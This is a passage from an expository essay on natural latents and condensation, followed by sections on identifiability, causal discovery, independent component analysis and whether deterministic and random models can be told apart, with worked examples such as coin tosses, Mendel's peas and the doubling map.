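*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a later paper, contains the main theorems. They concern when one observer, Alice, can be sure that her latent variables translate into those of another observer, Bob, whichever ones he uses.

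A tiny artificial language from Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, is enough to show how the theorems work. A fair coin chooses the topic of a three-word text. If the topic is animals, each word is *cat* or *dog* with equal probability. If it is tools, each word is *hammer* or *saw*. Alice and Bob see only the words, and Alice posits the topic as a latent variable. It has two properties:

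- *Mediation.* Once Alice knows the topic, one word gives her no further information about another. The topic explains all the dependence between them.
- *Redundancy.* Any single word is enough to determine the topic.

A latent variable with both properties is a *natural latent*.

Bob explains the same texts by who wrote them. He thinks there are three authors, two who write only about animals and one who writes only about tools. He thinks they otherwise choose their words in the same way. The author also mediates between the words, and anyone who knows who wrote a text can work out its topic.

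Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediating variable always determines every redundant variable. Suppose we know the author, which makes the first two words independent of each other. We can still read the topic from either word, and the two readings always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so once we know the author, only one topic is possible.

Alice can therefore translate "the topic is animals" into Bob's terms as "the author is one of these two". Bob can't translate back, because the words never show which of the two animal writers wrote them. If his latent variable were natural too, each variable would determine the other, so the two would differ only in their labels.

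Natural latents are also the only latent variables with this guarantee. Bob could have used the first word as his latent variable, since it accounts for everything it shares with the second. So if Alice wants a variable that she can recover from any mediator Bob might choose, she must be able to recover it from the first word alone. The same argument applies to the second word, so her variable must satisfy the redundancy condition.

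This theorem proves a version of the uniqueness claim under three assumptions. Alice and Bob divide what they see into the same observables, they give the same probability to every combination of those observables, and Bob's latent variable explains all the dependence between them. Their shared predictions don't have to be right. Two astrologers who agreed about everything could translate perfectly between their concepts, so the theorem doesn't help establish the existence claim.

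### Two thousand coin tosses

Both conditions hold exactly in the artificial language. Wentworth and Lorell also work through a case where they don't. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first.

The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. The winner of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same winner. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about who won the first. In its approximate form, the theorem guarantees that the mediator determines the redundant variable up to an uncertainty of

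mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Without any information, the uncertainty about the winner would be 1 bit. The true uncertainty for someone who knows the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is somewhat loose. Nearly all of that remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

Neither of these two variables is a natural latent, though. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the winner accounts for less than one of them. The exact bias accounts for all of it, but it has endless decimal places that 1,000 tosses can't reveal. Rounding the bias gives a compromise:

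| Latent variable | Shared information left unexplained | Uncertainty after seeing one batch |
|---|---|---|
| whether the bias is above one half | 2.9 bits | 0.04 bits |
| which tenth of the range the bias is in | 1.0 bits | 0.3 bits |
| which hundredth of the range the bias is in | 0.01 bits | 2.3 bits |
| the exact bias | none | unlimited |

The trade-off remains with longer batches. With a million tosses in each, the batches would share about 8.9 bits, and a suitably finer rounding would leave errors about as large as rounding to tenths does here. Those errors would be a smaller fraction of the shared information, and in that sense the bias comes close to being a natural latent.

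An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be read with certainty from each observable, and the observables are independent given its value. If one word in a hundred came from the wrong topic, no word would reveal the topic for certain, so the language would have no exact natural latent. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution picked at random would almost certainly not have one. Two jointly Gaussian variables have one only if they are independent or one determines the other.

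*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains the failure with two older definitions of common information. One is the most information that each variable determines with certainty on its own. The other is the least information that a third variable must contain to explain all the dependence between the two. A natural latent exists when the two amounts are equal, but in general they differ.

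In practice the theory depends on approximation, which is often good enough. In the language with one wrong word in a hundred, for example, the topic still mediates exactly, and a single word leaves only 0.08 bits of doubt about the topic. But it is not clear how many real systems come this close. In the post that announced their paper, Wentworth and Lorell reported a fatal flaw in their proof that a looser kind of natural latent, which may be partly random, guarantees one of the strict kind. The proof would have widened the theory's reach.

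### Observers who almost agree

The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Real observers rarely do, even if long experience brings their predictions closer together.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, found that two observers who almost agree can still have very different natural latents. Suppose that someone sends a random message of a million bits down a cable. Alice is nearly certain that the cable delivers it intact, and Bob is nearly certain that it delivers only noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Fifty bits of evidence would bring either of them round to the other's view, so their probability distributions are about 50 bits apart on a standard measure of distance. But Alice's natural latent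 is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks that the two ends of the cable have nothing in common.

Alice and Bob expect completely different things from the cable, so there is no obvious reason why their concepts should match, and Wentworth and Lorell themselves suspect that the measure of distance is partly to blame. The example still matters, because fifty bits is not much evidence. A reliable engineer could provide that much in a one-sentence report on the cable, and Bob would then have to replace his concepts altogether. A natural latent can therefore be stable across observers who share all their evidence and still have to be replaced when they learn something new.

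Wentworth and Lorell later added a positive result for latent variables built by one particular procedure. The result limits how far two observers' versions of such a variable can diverge, but the limit grows with the number of observables, and they call it "mediocre".

### Filing many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, but most subjects need many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, concerns how to divide a description into such parts.

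*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) illustrates the idea with an information desk. The clerks keep what they know in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the clerks should keep one notebook on differential equations with both tags rather than repeat the material in two notebooks.

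In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent variable contributes to a particular set of observables, and everything that contributes to an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. One latent variable is *above* another if it contributes to all the same observables and some more. For any group of observables, the *conditioned score* is

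Σ *H*(latent variable | all latent variables above it)

where the sum covers every latent variable that contributes to at least one member of the group. Conditioning on the variables above is fair because the clerk always fetches those notebooks too. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the group, and a *perfect condensation* reaches that minimum for every group.

Here is the number of bits a clerk would have to fetch to answer questions about Kirchner's three-word texts:

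| How the information is filed | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| the whole text in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| the topic once, then one bit for each word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last column matters for ordinary compression, and there the single notebook does as well as any other system. The conditioned score also includes the smaller questions, which favours keeping the topic separate. Demski (2026), in *Condensation & Relevance*, calls this advantage "local relevance", because someone can answer a typical question from a small part of what is stored.

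The same thing happens on a larger scale with 36 points on a page, in four clusters arranged as two pairs, with the clusters in each pair close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Another feeds a list of random numbers into a neural network that outputs all 36 points together. A third has variables for the shape, the centre of each pair and the centre of each cluster, and scatters the points around the cluster centres. All three can describe the same distribution. But answering a question about the last point requires every variable in the first two models, while in the third it requires only the shape, the centres of that point's pair and cluster, and the point's own scatter. The third model's score is good but not perfect, because a cluster's centre can be estimated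 only roughly from one point.

Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations agree. If two observers each have one, then each latent variable in one condensation, together with everything above it, determines the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa. If the scores are only close to perfect, some information may have leaked into neighbouring latent variables. One observer may then need a slightly larger group of variables to recover the other's concept, and some uncertainty may remain, but the theorem limits how much.

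Natural latents are a special case. A natural latent can be turned into a condensation by tagging it for every observable and adding one latent variable for each observable's own details. Conversely, all the latent variables in a condensation that contribute to more than one member of a group together form a weaker kind of natural latent. An observer can recover it from all but one of the group's observables, but not always from each one alone. Each observable is enough on its own only if almost everything that any members share is shared by all of them. The 36 points as a whole don't meet this requirement, because points in the same cluster share a centre that the others don't.

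Some data have no perfect or nearly perfect condensation. One example is two fair coin tosses together with a third observable, whether the coins match. Any two of these observables are independent, so no notebook could usefully serve two of them, and each needs one bit of its own. A clerk answering all three questions must therefore fetch three bits, although two would be enough, since any two answers imply the third.

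### Structure at every scale

Two observers would agree most clearly if each concept of one could be paired with one concept of the other. Eisenstat expects this when the concepts are well separated, meaning roughly that any two of them contribute to very different sets of observables. From a few scattered glimpses of a photograph, an observer may learn where a tree is but not the shape of a particular twig, so the tree and the twig are separate concepts. A large branch is harder to separate from the tree, because an observer who has not glimpsed the branch may not know the tree's shape very well, so information about the two gets mixed.

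A random walk has no separation of scales. Consider a walker who takes 100 steps, tossing a coin before each to choose left or right. One observer summarises the walk by the position at step 50, then at steps 25 and 75, and so on. Another starts with steps 40 and 60. Both hierarchies of latent variables are sensible, but the first observer's "position at step 50" has no counterpart in the second's. Knowing the positions at steps 40 and 60 allows an estimate of it with a typical error of about two steps, compared with seven without them. So a few of one observer's variables nearly determine each of the other's, even though their concepts don't match one to one.

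A magnet at its critical temperature raises the same problem. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. At the critical temperature, aligned patches contain smaller opposing patches, which contain smaller ones again, with no typical size. Physicists usually handle this by replacing blocks of magnets with averages, and they can choose the blocks in different ways. Eisenstat lists both the random walk and the critical magnet as cases that still need analysis, and would like to know what his theorem implies about two different choices of blocks. Both cases are hard for the view that nature divides into discrete concepts, because there seem to be many equally good divisions, each slightly different from the others.

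### One molecule in a gas

A gas in equilibrium is a much better case. Even a small region contains so many molecules that it gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and any other region gives nearly the same estimate. If the regions are not too close together, their details are approximately independent once we know the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent.

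Someone might object that this is only because we care about large-scale behaviour. Pressure gives no information about where a particular molecule is, so it would seem useless to an observer who cared only about that molecule.

Wentworth answers that caring about something doesn't make it predictable. Even quite detailed measurements of the gas now predict the molecule's position much later hardly any better than pressure, volume and temperature do. Each collision magnifies a small error in a molecule's direction perhaps a hundredfold, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Ten extra decimal places of precision would therefore extend the prediction by about five collisions, or less than a billionth of a second. An observer who wanted only some very fine detail of the later position couldn't predict it at all, and would need no concepts for that purpose.

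A vast range of possible observers falls between a person with a pressure gauge and a being that could track every molecule exactly. Nearly all of them would make their best long-range predictions about a gas using the same few quantities, and their goals make little difference to this.

Wentworth accepts that observers' instruments can still make a difference. What an observer can measure determines which states of the world it can tell apart, and a natural latent summarises only what the observer can measure. An observer with different senses might therefore have different natural latents. Shalizi and Moore reached much the same conclusion about macrostates.

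Wentworth argues that this matters less for observers with general intelligence. In some games the players don't learn how to win until late, so they do better if they gather information and build tools that would be useful for many possible goals. A mind shaped by such problems would learn many concepts and could pick up others when it needed them. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they built thermal cameras. Wentworth thinks that if another intelligent being cared about some odd arrangement of molecules, we could understand its concept once we turned our attention to it.

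That seems plausible for people and for machines with access to similar instruments. But an observer that can learn a concept need not use it, so the argument better supports the claim that observers can translate between their concepts than the claim that they must share one set. The argument is also only qualitative, since nobody has calculated how quickly the effects of differences in observers' original senses would fade as they extend their instruments.

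### What the critics objected to

Chan and colleagues wrote before the 2025 theorems and condensation, and this later work answers some of their objections. One objection was that Wentworth's early results concerned infinite distances or infinitely many variables. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance may leave out the very concepts we use. Wentworth agreed, and found the finite case harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems largely meet this objection because they apply to as few as two observables and have explicit error bounds.

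Chan and colleagues also pointed out that information theory doesn't account for the computation needed to translate between latent variables. Some functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and modern cryptography relies on them. If Bob's latent variable is a scrambled version of Alice's, each determines the other, but Alice may still never work out what Bob means. The newer theorems have the same limitation, because they prove that a translation exists but finding it could take too long to be feasible.

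There is also no theorem showing that minds or machines learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive reason to expect that they do. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between observables, so using it helps a system that has limited room to store information. But experiments are needed to find out how far separately trained neural networks share concepts.

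Condensation has been tested little. Kirchner calculated scores for features taken from GPT-2, an early language model. On the openings of children's stories, a method that looks for rarely active features did better than a standard statistical method, and both did better than random features. One feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which includes nearly every word of the opening. Kirchner notes that these experiments compare ways of extracting features and don't test Eisenstat's central claim, that two good condensations of the same data will agree.

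### Who divides up the observables?

The most serious objection in Chan and colleagues' critique is that redundancy depends on the choice of observables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. If the observables are the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But we can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. The two descriptions contain the same information, and physicists use both.

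Even the size of the observables matters. The loading of a loaded die is a good approximate natural latent over a thousand rolls if we treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. If each roll is a separate observable, we can't recover the loading from any one of them, because a single roll reveals almost nothing about it. Wentworth and Lorell sensibly recommend grouping observables for this reason, but someone has to find the right grouping first.

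Kirchner ran into the same difficulty with short passages taken at random from web pages. No method found concepts that did noticeably better than treating each word separately. Kirchner suggests that the problem was using word positions ("first word", "second word" and so on) as the observables, and doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. Phrases and clauses might have worked better.

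Wentworth replies that the way to divide the world into observables follows from physics. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it is natural to treat separate regions of space and time as separate observables, rather than use variables that each mix five distant regions. Animals' senses don't deliver such mixtures either. How we describe what happens inside a region doesn't affect mediation or redundancy, which depend only on the information each observable contains.

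This is the best argument in the programme for the privilege claim, because it is based on how the parts of a system affect one another. The hammer tap gave a similar reason to prefer the position and velocity of the mass on a spring to their sum and difference. But the argument doesn't determine how large the regions should be, and it is less useful for subjects such as texts or markets, where distance in space is often irrelevant. Chan and colleagues also doubt that it excludes the centre of mass, which is a legitimate variable even though it combines the positions of particles that may be far apart.

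Even with the observables fixed, natural latents don't single out particular variables. A gear's rotation speed and temperature can both be estimated from any sizeable piece of it, but so can two different mixtures of speed and temperature, and a natural latent that contains one pair also contains the other. Condensation can sometimes separate speed from temperature. If some observables are thermometer readings and others are speed-sensor readings, temperature and speed contribute to different sets of observables and belong in different notebooks. If every instrument responded to both, they would share a notebook, and condensation would provide no basis for preferring speed and temperature to the mixtures.

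Eisenstat calls the starting variables "givens" instead of observables because, as Demski explains, dividing experience into variables already imposes concepts on it, and the givens may be concepts that the observers already hold. Eisenstat therefore thinks of the theory as describing what different observers can have in common, without assuming that one way of representing the world is right for everyone. Demski replies that the mathematics supports a stronger conclusion, because once the givens are fixed, it specifies a correct set of latent variables, up to translation, whenever a perfect condensation exists. Both descriptions are fair, since the theory supports the uniqueness claim under its conditions but doesn't guarantee that two observers who start from different givens will end up with the same concepts.

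## When do data leave only one model standing?

Two observers can predict the same data and still disagree about what produces them. Suppose someone repeatedly weighs two parcels together on a scale that makes small random errors, and the readings average 5 kilograms. One observer thinks the parcels weigh 2 and 3 kilograms, and another thinks they weigh 1 and 4. More weighings of both parcels together can't show who is right, but weighing one parcel alone would.

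### Identifiability

Economists met this problem early, because records of prices and quantities mix the behaviour of buyers with that of sellers. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. The first infers a probability distribution from the observations, and the second infers the behaviour that produced that distribution. Noise and small samples affect only the first step. Identification concerns the second, so it can fail even with unlimited data.

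Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, start from the usual definition. Each candidate model *M* predicts a distribution *P*(*M*) for the data. The model is identifiable if the map from models to distributions is *injective*, meaning that two different models never lead to the same distribution:

if *P*(*M*₁) = *P*(*M*₂), then *M*₁ = *M*₂

The parcels fail this test, since weights of 2 and 3 kilograms give the same distribution of readings as weights of 1 and 4. But Basse and Bojinov also apply the definition to a single feature of a model. A feature is identifiable if it is the same in all candidates that predict the same distribution. The parcels' total weight is identifiable, although their separate weights are not.

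Requiring *M*₁ and *M*₂ to be identical is usually too strict, because it would count a change of units as a different model. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) therefore also defines identifiability *up to equivalence*. Two models with the same *P*(*M*) may then differ only in ways that someone has declared harmless, such as the order or names of the variables. If the harmless differences are those a translation can remove, this definition is very close to the uniqueness claim.

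An identifiability theorem shows that at most one candidate model fits the data, up to translation. It gives no reason to think that the true model is among the candidates, so it can't support the existence claim. For example, if we assume that the parcels weigh the same, the readings identify the weight of each as 2.5 kilograms, but this result is wrong if the assumption is wrong.

"Unlimited data" also has to mean the full probability distribution, which an endless record doesn't always reveal. Hennig (2023), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, considers readings that all share one random error and also have their own errors, such as those from a thermometer with an unknown fixed offset. The typical size of such offsets affects the distribution, so it is identifiable by the definition above. But even infinitely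 many readings from one thermometer reflect only one offset, so we would need many thermometers to learn how much the offsets vary.

### Duhem and Quine

Philosophers call the general problem *underdetermination* and associate it with the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two kinds. One, *holist* underdetermination, arises because a prediction usually depends on several assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is false. For example, Uranus departed from its predicted orbit because of an unseen planet, but Mercury did so because Newton's law of gravity is inaccurate.

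*Contrastive* underdetermination arises when the same evidence supports rival theories equally well. The encyclopedia's example is a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. A failure of identifiability is an exact version of this problem, in which we can prove that no further evidence of the same kind will distinguish the rival theories.

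Quine suspected that even all possible evidence would leave a choice between incompatible theories of the world. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the general thesis "little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction". He has a point, because evidence can support one theory more than another even when both imply it. Zhang (2009), in *Underdetermination in causal inference*, makes the question more manageable by specifying background assumptions and a standard of success. Whether any method could meet that standard is then a mathematical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

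### Which way does the arrow point?

Suppose that *X* follows a bell curve, or *Gaussian* distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that *X* affects *Y*:

*Y* = 0.6*X* + noise

Suppose *X* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and *Y* = 0.6*X* + noise, where the noise is Gaussian, independent of *X*, and has mean 0 and variance 0.64. Then *Y* has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.64 = 1, and the product of *X* and *Y* averages 0.6. In the reverse model, *Y* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and *X* = 0.6*Y* + noise, where the noise has the same distribution as before but is independent of *Y*. Both models give the same means, variances and average product. These completely determine a Gaussian distribution of two variables, so the two models predict the same distribution of data.

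They also agree about what we should expect when we *see* that *X* is 2, namely that *Y* will average 1.2. They disagree about what happens when we *set* *X* to 2. If *X* affects *Y*, then *Y* will still average 1.2. If *Y* affects *X*, our intervention overrides that influence and leaves *Y* alone, so *Y* will average 0. A third model, in which some unrecorded quantity affects both, can reproduce the same data as well:

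| What we do | *X* affects *Y* | *Y* affects *X* | Something else affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| see that *X* is 2 | *Y* averages 1.2 | *Y* averages 1.2 | *Y* averages 1.2 |
| set *X* to 2 | *Y* averages 1.2 | *Y* averages 0 | *Y* averages 0 |
| set *Y* to 2 | *X* averages 0 | *X* averages 1.2 | *X* averages 0 |

Unlike the energy and amplitude descriptions of the mass on the spring, these three models can't be translated into one another, because they predict different results for the same actions. At most one is right, and two experiments would show which.

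### Causal graphs

*Causal discovery* is the attempt to infer from data which variables directly affect which others. It usually represents these effects as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and no path of arrows leading back to its starting point. With three or more variables, we can sometimes infer the arrows' directions from data collected without intervening, because a graph implies that certain variables are independent once we know certain others.

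Suppose a fire makes smoke, which sets off an alarm. Once we know whether there is smoke, knowing whether there is a fire doesn't help us predict the alarm. The same would be true if alarms caused smoke and smoke caused fires, or if smoke caused both alarms and fires. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) uses three graphs of this form to illustrate *Markov equivalence*, which holds between graphs that imply exactly the same independences.

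When two arrows in a graph point into the same variable, however, the data reveal the direction of both. Suppose a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and that neither makes the other more likely. If the car won't start and the battery turns out to be fine, the tank is more likely to be empty. So the two causes are independent until we know about their common effect, whereas fire and alarm are dependent until we know about the smoke.

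Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*, where two variables with no arrow between them both point to a third. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes. Researchers usually report a class as one graph, with arrowheads only where every graph in the class has them.

Even this requires assuming *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. The heater and the cooling system that worked against it would violate this assumption if their effects always cancelled exactly. The temperature would then be independent of the heater's setting, and a causal discovery program might conclude that the heater doesn't affect the temperature.

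Markov equivalence classes are small on average if every graph is equally likely, no arrows form loops, and the data include every common cause. But Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the average class can be exponentially large for random graphs that have few arrows, allow unrecorded common causes, or contain loops. Since real systems often have all three features, an enormous number of causal models may fit even unlimited passive data.

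### Getting the direction from the noise

*Guide, Not Bind* (2026) lists three known ways to make the direction identifiable: noise that isn't Gaussian, effects that aren't linear, and data from interventions or over time. To see how the first works, let *X* be equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and let *Y* be *X* plus independent noise with the same distribution. Whatever *X* is, *Y* is spread over a range of width 2. But the range of *X* depends on *Y*. When *Y* is 0, *X* could be anywhere between −1 and 1, but when *Y* is 1.9, *X* must be between 0.9 and 1. So no model of the form "*X* is a multiple of *Y* plus independent noise" can fit the data.

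The argument works only if we have already excluded more complicated models. A model in which *Y* affects *X*, and the noise in *X* shrinks as *Y* approaches its limits, would also fit perfectly. To prefer the first model, we have to assume that noise is added to the effect and doesn't depend on the size of the cause. That is often reasonable, for example when the noise comes from an instrument with known errors, but the distribution of *X* and *Y* can't justify it. Even with assumptions of this sort, more than one model may remain. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that they can divide a Markov equivalence class into smaller classes that still contain several graphs.

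### Unmixing two voices

So far we have taken the variables as given. *Independent component analysis* is a method for estimating latent variables from mixtures of them. For instance, if two people talk at once and two microphones each record a different weighted sum of their voices, we can use the method to try to separate the recordings into independent sources.

Two independent sources can't be recovered from recordings of their linear mixtures if both are Gaussian. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variances are also independent and Gaussian, so the recordings don't show which pair is the original. Two independent coin tosses, each scored as 1 or −1, can be distinguished from their sum and difference, because the sum and difference depend on each other. If the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, and if the sum is 0, the difference must be 2 or −2. According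 to a 1994 theorem by Pierre Comon, which *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) summarises, linear mixtures determine independent sources up to order and scale if at most one source is Gaussian.

The theorem establishes more than uniqueness up to translation, because it excludes the sum and difference of the coin tosses even though they translate perfectly into the tosses. It therefore conditionally supports the privilege claim. If the world really contains independent sources, those sources are the right variables, up to order and scale, regardless of anyone's interests. Natural latents couldn't distinguish a gear's speed and temperature from two mixtures of them, but this method could if speed and temperature varied independently and at most one was Gaussian.

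Allowing any smooth, reversible mixing ruins the result. Georges Darmois found a general construction in the early 1950s, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses it as a standard counterexample. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights:

1. Replace each person's height with its percentile in the whole population.
2. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height.

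A person's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height are both evenly spread from 0 to 100. They are also independent, because at every height a tenth of the people are in the lightest tenth for that height. These percentiles are therefore two independent "sources" of height and weight, but if we start with weight percentile and then rank height among people of the same weight, we get a different pair. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that reshuffling such solutions produces infinitely many more, so independent components exist for almost any data and their existence means very little.

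### What different environments add

A change in conditions can make the model unique again. The two Gaussian sources each had variance 1. If the first source has variance 4 in a second environment, the sum and difference of the sources are no longer independent there. Their covariance is the first source's variance minus the second's, which is 0 in the original environment and 3 in the new one. Only the original sources are independent in both environments, and data from either environment alone would not identify them.

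Similar reasoning works for nonlinear mixtures. If we also record a time period, a label or an experimental condition, and the sources' distributions change with it in sufficiently varied ways, the sources become identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats this as the main recent solution to the identifiability problem. The extra variable has to provide new information, and *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) shows informally why we can't calculate it from the data. If the extra variable were a recording that is the sum of two voices, anyone who knew the recording and one voice could work out the other, so the voices would no longer be independent given that variable.

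Researchers can also restrict the mixing instead of collecting more varied data. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does this with sparsity conditions, which limit how the sources influence the observables. Researchers in causal representation learning combine these methods with causal discovery to try to recover both the latent variables and the causal arrows between them, usually from data on several interventions.

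### Mendel's peas

In *Position*, a paper on scientific discovery with machine learning, McCormick (2026) uses the term *identifying structure* for whatever makes questions about a mechanism answerable. This includes assumptions about the mechanism and about how it produces the measurements, as well as data collection under conditions where rival mechanisms would produce different results.

His main example comes from Gregor Mendel's experiments. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, and then crossed the hybrid offspring with each other. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the proportions 9:3:3:1. In a rival model, inheritance plays no role. One coin toss makes each pea round with probability 3/4, and another makes it yellow with probability 3/4. Since 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, this model predicts the same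 proportions. But if we cross a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coin model still predicts 9:3:3:1.

McCormick also trained neural networks on simulated peas and tested them on this second cross. He trained sixty networks only on offspring of the first cross, and another sixty on several kinds of cross, each with a label. He measured disagreement by adding up how far each network's four probabilities were from the group's average. Among the networks that predicted nearly as well as the best in their group, disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the second group also trained on examples of the second cross. It does show that networks can be about equally accurate on the kinds of cross they were trained on and still disagree about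 another.

The general argument consists of three propositions. The first two show that if each set of measurements depends on its own latent variable, we can replace that variable with any reversible function of it, such as its logarithm, and adjust the measurement rule to compensate. The data don't change, with or without noise, so claims such as that a latent variable has a linear effect need support from outside the data. The third is that if two mechanisms fit the data but answer some question differently, any method that always gives a single answer will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

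One reply is to choose the simplest mechanism. McCormick answers that simplicity is an identifying assumption, so researchers should state which kind of simplicity they mean and which alternatives it excludes. This seems right, and Gaines made the same kind of assumption in choosing the smallest machine. McCormick also accepts that science can proceed without full identification. For example, nineteenth-century reformers who blamed disease on bad air built sewers that improved health, though researchers had to compare water supplies and do laboratory work to show that germs were responsible.

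### What a robot needs to know

Kori and Russo apply these ideas to *world models*, which programs use to predict what will happen next, often as a result of their own actions. In their example, a robot sees images of a red block and a blue block on a table and pushes the blocks. The robot's model has to identify the objects in the images, describe how they affect one another, and predict what a push will do.

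Data determine each of these parts up to a different equivalence. Two models can list the blocks in opposite orders and use different coordinates without differing in substance, as long as each model uses its own order and coordinates throughout. Ambiguity in the causal graph matters more, because passive data determine the graph only up to a Markov equivalence class, and graphs in the same class can imply different effects of an action, as the two models of *X* and *Y* did.

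Predictions that depend on the robot's actions aren't necessarily causal either. Suppose the robot learns from recordings of a person who pushed the red block only when the table was already tilting. The block usually moved after a push, but it might have moved without the push. Kori and Russo therefore require either that the actions were random or that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome.

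They recommend aiming for the weakest equivalence that preserves the prediction, intervention or decision the model is for. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the choice of equivalence depend on the model's purpose. A robot that pushes blocks, for example, has to distinguish models that a program for predicting images could treat as the same. The purpose determines only which differences matter to the robot, and doesn't affect what happens when the robot pushes the block.

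### Double it and drop the whole part

An intervention settled the direction of the arrow between *X* and *Y*. Interventions and better instruments help less in determining whether a process is deterministic or random. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (Nolland, 2025) discusses a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. Applied repeatedly, starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. An instrument that reports only whether the number is below or above one half would record below, above, below, below, above, above.

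If the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, these reports have the same distribution as tosses of a fair coin. Each report gives the first binary digit after the point, and each doubling shifts the digits one place to the left, so the reports list the starting number's binary digits in order. Those digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. After ten reports, we know the starting number to within 1/1,024, but ten doublings have stretched that interval over the whole range, so the next report is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

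A finer instrument that reports the first two binary digits would rule out independent coin tosses, since a number that begins 01 can only lead to one that begins 10 or 11. It wouldn't rule out randomness, because a process that stores two digits, drops the first at each step and adds a new one by tossing a coin predicts exactly the same reports as the deterministic model. For an instrument that reads ten digits, a random process that stores ten does the same. Setting the number ourselves wouldn't settle the matter either, unless we could set infinitely many digits. If we set only the first ten, then under both models we will get the ten reports we chose, followed by unpredictable ones.

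Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, shows that every random process has a deterministic equivalent. Its hidden state is the entire sequence of past and future outcomes, and its rule moves one place along that sequence at each step. Werndl calls this "a cheat" because the state already contains those outcomes.

Her results in the other direction don't rely on a trick. For a wide class of deterministic systems, any instrument with finitely many possible readings produces a record in which the present reading doesn't always determine the next. This class includes the steady rotation of a point around a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn, which isn't chaotic. Some systems that scientists use, including certain models of colliding balls and Edward Lorenz's weather equations, are mathematically equivalent to sequences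 of independent random draws when we observe them at regular intervals, though the instrument that would reveal this may be very unnatural.

She also asks what happens as instruments improve. No process with independent outcomes can imitate such a system at every level of precision, because nearby states lead to nearby states. Random processes in which the next outcome depends only on the present one can, with a different process for each level. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl, 2011) extends these results to continuous time.

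John Winnie argued that we should prefer the deterministic description because it stays the same, while each improvement in precision requires a new random process. Werndl objects that this argument can also lead us to choose determinism when the random description is preferable. In *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models*, she suggests using indirect evidence instead. Newton's laws have successfully described many things besides colliding balls, which is a reason to prefer a Newtonian model of the balls to a random process that fits nothing else. This is reasonable, and it means that evidence from the rest of science may settle a choice that data from one system can't.

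### Is this realism?

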